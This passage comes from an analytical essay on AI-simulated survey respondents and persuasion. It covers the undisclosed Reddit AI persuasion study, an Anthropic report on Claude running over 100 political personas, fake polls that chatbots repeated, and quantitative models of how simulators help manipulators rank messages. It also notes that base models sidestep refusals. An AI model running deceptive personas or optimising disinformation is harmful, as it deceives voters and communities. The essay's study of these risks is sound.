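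The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. Researchers can't learn from an archive how a poster would have reacted to a new comment, so the two methods test slightly different things. But that limitation is a reason to recruit volunteers, as researchers have done for large experiments on political persuasion.

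The university at first called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch later learned that the team had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the university promised stricter reviews. Reddit removed the accounts and considered legal action. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the team apologised, gave up publication and permanently stopped using the data. As a result, other researchers cannot resolve the doubts about the numbers.

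### Political operations and the forecast of swarms

Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025) describes a commercial operation that used the company's Claude models to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. Its operators served several clients with different aims. They used Claude to help write the personas' posts and to decide when each persona should like, share or comment on other people's posts, in keeping with its politics.

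The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. The operators seem to have wanted steady contact more than viral posts, so this was not necessarily a failure by their standard. The number of interactions is weak evidence of influence, because a persona that likes a stranger's post has interacted with a real account even if the stranger never notices.

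Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect much more capable operations in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*. They describe groups of AI personas that keep lasting identities, remember past conversations, coordinate with one another and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. Such a swarm could join a community and make a fringe view look like the general opinion there.

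The article forecasts this danger from what models and coordinated software can already do. It does not measure the effect of a working swarm. The Anthropic case shows that someone can already run many consistent personas at once, and the Reddit accounts show that people may mistake such personas for humans. Neither case shows that a false majority changes what a community believes, or that a large swarm would escape filters that caught most of a group of 34 accounts.

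### How much fidelity a fake needs

A single fake person can be convincing without representing the group accurately. Readers on Reddit saw one supposed Black man with one opinion, and real Black men hold many different opinions, so nothing in the comment could prove it false. Outsiders might even find a stereotyped portrayal, which models often produce, more convincing. Westwood likewise aimed for individuals that a researcher would find reasonable, rather than a match to the population.

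Westwood's simulated respondents were much less believable as a group than individually. They named 75% of state capitals correctly, which is far too many for ordinary Americans. Among those over 65, 94% owned their homes, but nobody under 30 did. A single such answer isn't suspicious, since plenty of 28-year-olds rent, but a few hundred respondents under 30 without one homeowner would be. The more fakes someone can examine together, the more realistic they have to be. Thirty fakes among 1,500 real respondents can therefore go unnoticed despite errors that would expose an all-fake sample.

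The percentages in a wholly invented poll have to look like the group's real ones, which should make it the hardest kind of fake to produce. But a poll that matched them perfectly would mislead nobody about public opinion, so forgers have to get the familiar figures about right and change only the one they want to misrepresent.

Two cases from 2026 suggest that even this is often unnecessary. In August, a previously unknown firm called Median Strategies published at least three polls, and the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, promoted one as evidence of her momentum. The firm then admitted making them up, as Peoples, Thomson-DeVeaux and Sweet (2026) report in *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys*. Major poll aggregators had left the polls out because the firm would not say who ran it, according to PBS News' *What to know about the fake election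 poll numbers*, and not because the percentages looked wrong.

Wedgewood Polls supplied aggregators with names and a description of its methods, and several of them, including *The New York Times*, used its figures. In October, the aggregator 50+1 obtained the firm's raw data, investigated, and asked for comment. *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026) reports that Wedgewood then admitted to fabrication. By then, chatbots were repeating the firm's numbers. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found them in 869 of about 152,000 answers to voters' questions, covering 15 of the 63 races it monitored.

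Neither case is known to have involved simulated respondents, and a forger can produce believable totals by copying other polls. Raw data are harder to fake because an analyst can check whether answers and traits are related as they are among real people, and silicon samples are worst at reproducing those relationships. AI may still make polls easier to fake, and *A troubling trend of fake polls* says that AI tools have made it trivial to fabricate a poll's paperwork, totals and subgroup tables. A more faithful simulator would help a forger most with the raw data, and so with deceiving the few people who ask to see them.

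## Whether more faithful simulation makes manipulation more effective

A flaw that ruins a study may not matter to a manipulator. Someone who wants to change people's minds can use a simulation that only ranks messages correctly by how persuasive they are. Researchers usually also need correct percentages, realistic differences between people and an accurate margin of error. Faking survey answers takes a much better simulation than persuasion does, because the answers have to look real.

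| Fault in the simulation | Consequence for a researcher | Consequence for someone choosing a message |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer is 10 points too favourable | Wrong estimate of opinion | None |
| Every effect is twice its real size | A study with too few people | None |
| Members of a group answer too much alike | Hidden minorities, false precision | None, if the order is still right |
| Messages come out in the wrong order | Wrong choice of what to test next | Wrong message |

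50+1 cites a February 2026 paper, *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, as an example of the fault in the top row. The paper questioned language models every day and compared their answers with high-quality polls from the 2024 election campaign. The models erred systematically in one direction, which would mislead anyone tracking opinion but not necessarily someone comparing two messages.

A manipulator can act on a correct forecast of a message's effect without understanding why the message works, but researchers often want to know why as well. Bickley repeats a warning by Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett that AI can create "illusions of understanding", in which people overestimate how much they have learned from a useful output.

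Many of the improvements researchers want would therefore do little for a manipulator. Training a model on past experimental results matters more for misuse, because it could help the model rank messages more accurately.

### What a better ranking is worth

The earlier formula for tailoring also gives a simple model of choosing one message for everybody. The inputs here are illustrative. If the true effects of k messages have a standard deviation of s, sending the one that the simulator ranks highest gains about

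r × s × m,

more than choosing at random. As before, r is the correlation between predicted and true effects, and m is the expected highest of k standard normal draws. The table assumes that s is 1 percentage point.

| Number of messages | m | Gain if r = 0.4 | Gain if r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.0 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |

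With ten messages, the more faithful simulator adds 0.7 points. If the effect is the share of people who change their answer, that is about 7,000 more people per million who see the message. An r of 0.85 is optimistic, because GPT-4 reached it across experiments on many subjects and did worse on rival messages about one subject. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports only modest accuracy for reactions on social media.

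A persuader can also make up for a poor simulator by writing more messages. Choosing among 1,000 messages with an r of 0.4 gains as much as choosing among ten with an r of 0.85. This works only if the extra messages differ in their effects, and a model's drafts are often much alike. The formula assumes that the simulator's errors follow a normal distribution. It doesn't allow for a message whose effect the simulator gets completely wrong, such as the bare repetition that persuaded some simulated listeners. A search through 1,000 drafts is more likely to turn up such a message than a search through ten.

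The alternative to a simulator is a test on real people. If n people see each message and their answers have a standard deviation of σ, the expected correlation between measured and true effects is about

r = s / √(s² + σ²/n).

If σ is 12 points, as in the earlier example of opinion change, testing each message on 27 people gives an r of 0.4, and testing each on 375 gives 0.85. For ten messages, a simulator with an r of 0.4 would therefore save the persuader a test on about 270 people, and one with an r of 0.85 would save a test on about 3,750. If the outcome is an evenly split yes/no choice, σ is 50 points, and these totals rise to about 4,800 and 65,000. An advertiser with a large online audience could run even the largest test, but a small charity or a lone fraudster probably could not.

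### Adding knowledge of subgroups

Suppose that each message's effect also varies between groups, with a standard deviation of τ = 0.3 points around its average. A persuader who knew every average effect perfectly would gain 1.54 points by sending the best of ten messages to everyone. One who also knew every group's response perfectly would gain

1.54 × √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.61 points,

only 0.07 more. Knowledge of subgroups is worth more to someone who ranks the average effects badly. With an r of 0.4 for the averages, perfect knowledge of the differences between groups would add 0.15 points. That combination is unlikely, though, since models seem to predict average effects better than they predict how effects differ.

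The result depends heavily on τ. If effects varied as much between groups as between messages, perfect knowledge of the subgroups would add 0.64 points. The 70% advantage that Timm and colleagues attribute to messages chosen for particular groups would require a τ of at least 1.4 points in this model. The gain of 0.43 points from tailoring in the British conversations is larger than 0.07, but the models there had information about individuals, who differ more than groups do.

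Better measurements could change all of these figures. The most useful would be measurements of r for rival messages on a single subject, preferably with a real action as the outcome, and of s with sampling error removed. Measuring τ is much harder. If σ is 12 points, an experiment needs about 1,600 people per message in each group to reduce the standard error to 0.3 points, so testing ten messages in four groups would take 64,000 people. This is partly why nobody can yet say with confidence how much a perfect simulator of subgroups would add.

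### Secrecy, live tests and small groups

Manipulators have long worked without simulated audiences. An advertiser can run ten versions of an ad and keep the one that gets the most clicks, and a fraudster can track which phone scripts bring in money. Live tests like these measure what people do, which simulations predict less reliably than what people say. Campaigns also used AI before chatbots existed. Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* (2023) quotes a campaign insider who says AI improved predictions of which voters were critical in 2016.

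A live test shows the message to real people, who can keep a copy of a false rumour, complain to the platform or warn others, and the platform may close the account. Testing on a simulation keeps the messages secret until the persuader chooses one and releases it. This secrecy helps less in a long campaign, where the persuader can learn from people's reactions along the way. It helps most when the persuader has only one attempt, as with a false story released on the night before an election.

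Simulations can also represent groups too small for a live test. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* gives the example of married male voters of retirement age in rural Illinois who have no college degree and lost a job in the last recession. Testing ten messages on 270 such men would be slow and conspicuous, but a model will produce a plausible answer immediately.

The essay adds that this accuracy is not guaranteed, and simulations have often done worst on small groups. A manipulator who trusts a stereotype may send a message that has no effect or puts people off. Someone with the right data could do better, since the survey-based personas of Lee and colleagues helped most with the smallest groups. A party or company that has surveyed a minority may therefore gain more from simulation than an outsider without such data.

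*MetaPersona* can build a population of any size for about the same small sum, but it notes that running the simulation usually costs more than creating the personas. This weakens the argument from low cost. Organisations with large advertising budgets would also save little, so cheap simulation matters more for people who could not previously afford to test anything.

On present evidence, better simulation would probably help manipulators most in training persuasion models, which learn to exploit a simulator's errors, and in testing messages they cannot risk trying on people. It would help much less if they already run thousands of ads.

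### Misuse statements in simulation papers

Papers on simulation methods warn about a different danger, that simulations will give wrong answers. Jang and colleagues say that simulated populations should not replace real survey data in settings relevant to policy. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) warns that broad categories can reinforce stereotypes, and calls for checks against real population data.

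Other concerns are about simulations that work. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that people could pre-test manipulative messages at scale or present simulated answers as genuine public opinion. Lee and colleagues warn of political microtargeting and opinion manipulation, and fear that organisations will use simulations instead of consulting hard-to-reach groups. They want anyone who deploys such a tool to report how accurately it assigned personas to groups and the sample size for each group.

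*MetaPersona* warns about optimised persuasion but also describes plans for a public demo. Users of its prototype need no programming, because they describe a task in words and filter the population by traits such as country, age and employment. The developers intend it for research and transparent analysis, but the same features would suit someone with other aims, such as optimising persuasion.

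Özkan calls the paper's negative findings a safety property, because they show what nobody can yet simulate. The licence for the released materials also excludes targeting individuals and profiling voters. This is only partly reassuring, because the same paper proposes a remedy for the failures it documents, in which the model describes the whole distribution once and a program then gives each simulated person an answer that fits their profile.

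None of these statements includes an estimate of how much the method would help a manipulator. Unusually, Ashokkumar and colleagues tried to measure a harmful use in their anti-vaccine test.

### Simulated focus groups in political parties

Political parties have lawful reasons to want simulated voters. They already use focus groups (moderated discussions among a small group of people) to understand voters and test messages. These take weeks to organise, while a simulation can produce results within hours. The insider quoted by Marginal Revolution had questioned simulated swing voters and Trump supporters by 2022 and found their responses "indistinguishable from real people". This is a practitioner's account, which is much weaker evidence than a published comparison.

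*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when a party should rely on a simulated group. The group's purpose matters most. If the party wants to see how voters form and defend their views together, the rules exclude simulation no matter how low the stakes are. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and leave out minority views. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, they also repeated themselves and soon ran out of new ideas.

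A simulation is better suited to choosing between messages, because the party is comparing a fixed set of options. The evidence that Novelli and colleagues require then depends on how serious a mistake would be.

| Use of the results | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Private brainstorming | Simulated voters, even without voter data |
| Limited and reversible decisions | Simulated voters based on real data, preferably checked with people |
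| Paid advertising and targeting | Simulation checked with people, then human groups or experiments before release |

They illustrate this with an invented campaign. Simulated swing voters prefer message A to message B, but real focus groups respond more strongly to B and raise doubts about A that the simulation missed. The party chooses B, simulates an opponent's attack on it, and tests the revised version on people again. In an interview with Karpas in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Novelli says that no party should base a decision such as joining an alliance on a simulated group.

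Simulated groups could also change how a party makes decisions. A faction could rerun the simulation until it got the result it wanted, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". Staff who rarely listen to real voters may lose the ability to tell polite agreement from enthusiasm. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece by Allen Porter in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, argues that the main danger is a plausible answer, since a campaign would quickly reject a ridiculous one. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, told Karpas that if politicians learn from AI what the public thinks and repeat it to the public, the invented opinion may become part of the reality that people respond to.

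Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that a party could use the same methods against voters, and they would ban three uses outright:

- simulating another party's voters in order to design attacks
- using simulated people to tune messages that discourage targeted groups from voting
- refining disinformation on simulated focus groups

They admit that writing down these bans would not ensure compliance, but argue that people could at least hold a party to a written rule. The ban on designing attacks is the hardest to defend, because it would also cover truthful criticism written for a rival's supporters. The other two bans target aims that are harmful in themselves. The rest of the framework does not distinguish between good and bad aims. For example, its advice to check a simulation with real people would also improve a disinformation campaign.

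### What each safeguard would stop

Withholding data, as Lee and colleagues did with their personas, protects the people in a dataset more than the audiences of a message. A manipulator would gain more from records of how people reacted to past messages, such as the experimental answers that Kolluri and colleagues collected, than from personas. Restricting those records would hinder research, since Lee and colleagues used two parts of that collection to test their own method. It also wouldn't affect the records that large advertisers and platforms already hold.

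Licences and usage policies place little burden on honest researchers. They can deter companies that fear a lawsuit or the loss of an account, but their wording has to cover the dangerous uses. A ban on targeting individuals, like the one in Özkan's licence, does not obviously cover choosing one deceptive message for a whole population, the use that simulation currently seems to help most. A licence on code also can't stop someone from copying the idea, and Özkan's way of getting a distribution mainly involves asking the model a different question.

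Refusals could constrain people who ignore a licence, but a model that refused to rank harmful messages would also hinder the agencies that rebut them. Refusals would also make it harder to study prejudice, because researchers need simulated people to give the unpleasant answers that real people give. Bickley points out that providers can change a model without notice, so a new refusal could interrupt a study halfway through. Determined users could avoid refusals by using a base model, which has not had the further training that teaches models to refuse. *Emulate or Estimate?* recommends base models for simulated respondents that write text, so the more faithful models may also have fewer safeguards.

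Disclosure rules deal with simulated answers that someone passes off as public opinion. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) revised its ethics code in June 2026, partly because of the growing use of AI, according to its summary of the changes (AAPOR, 2026). Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026), only human beings count as respondents, and researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". They must identify simulated cases, explain how they produced them, and report the number of human responses. They must also disclose what they used AI for and how they checked its output. A task force developed a tool for such disclosures alongside its report, *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026).

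These rules would have prevented the confusion over Axios's simulated "people", and complying takes little more than a few lines in a methods statement. The Public Sentiment Institute, for example, would have to tell readers how many of its respondents were human. But only people who want a good professional reputation have much reason to comply. The revised code did not prevent the fake polls of August 2026, which AAPOR (2026) condemned after their maker called them a "short-term social experiment". Disclosure rules also have no effect on a campaign that tests manipulative messages on simulated voters and publishes nothing.

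The law can apply to people outside the profession. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour when significant harm is likely. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability with similar harm. A chatbot that talks elderly widows out of their savings would be an obvious case. It is less clear whether the Act would prohibit a simulator that helped a human fraudster choose a script, because the victim never deals with the AI system.

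A similar gap could affect elections. The Act classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, which brings extra duties, but it exempts tools whose output does not reach people directly, such as those for organising a campaign's logistics. A party could argue that this exemption covers a simulated focus group because voters see only the resulting advertisement, though a regulator could reply that choosing what to tell voters is not logistics. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so these rules should have little effect on academic work.

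The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising requires labels on political ads and restricts the use of personal data to target them online. Campaigns need a person's explicit consent to use their data this way, and they may not profile people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity or political opinions. A campaign could still simulate a minority without using any voter's data, but it would have trouble delivering the resulting message to that group alone. The regulation therefore restricts tailoring messages to groups, which adds little in the model above unless groups respond very differently. It does not stop a campaign from using a simulation to choose a single message for everybody.
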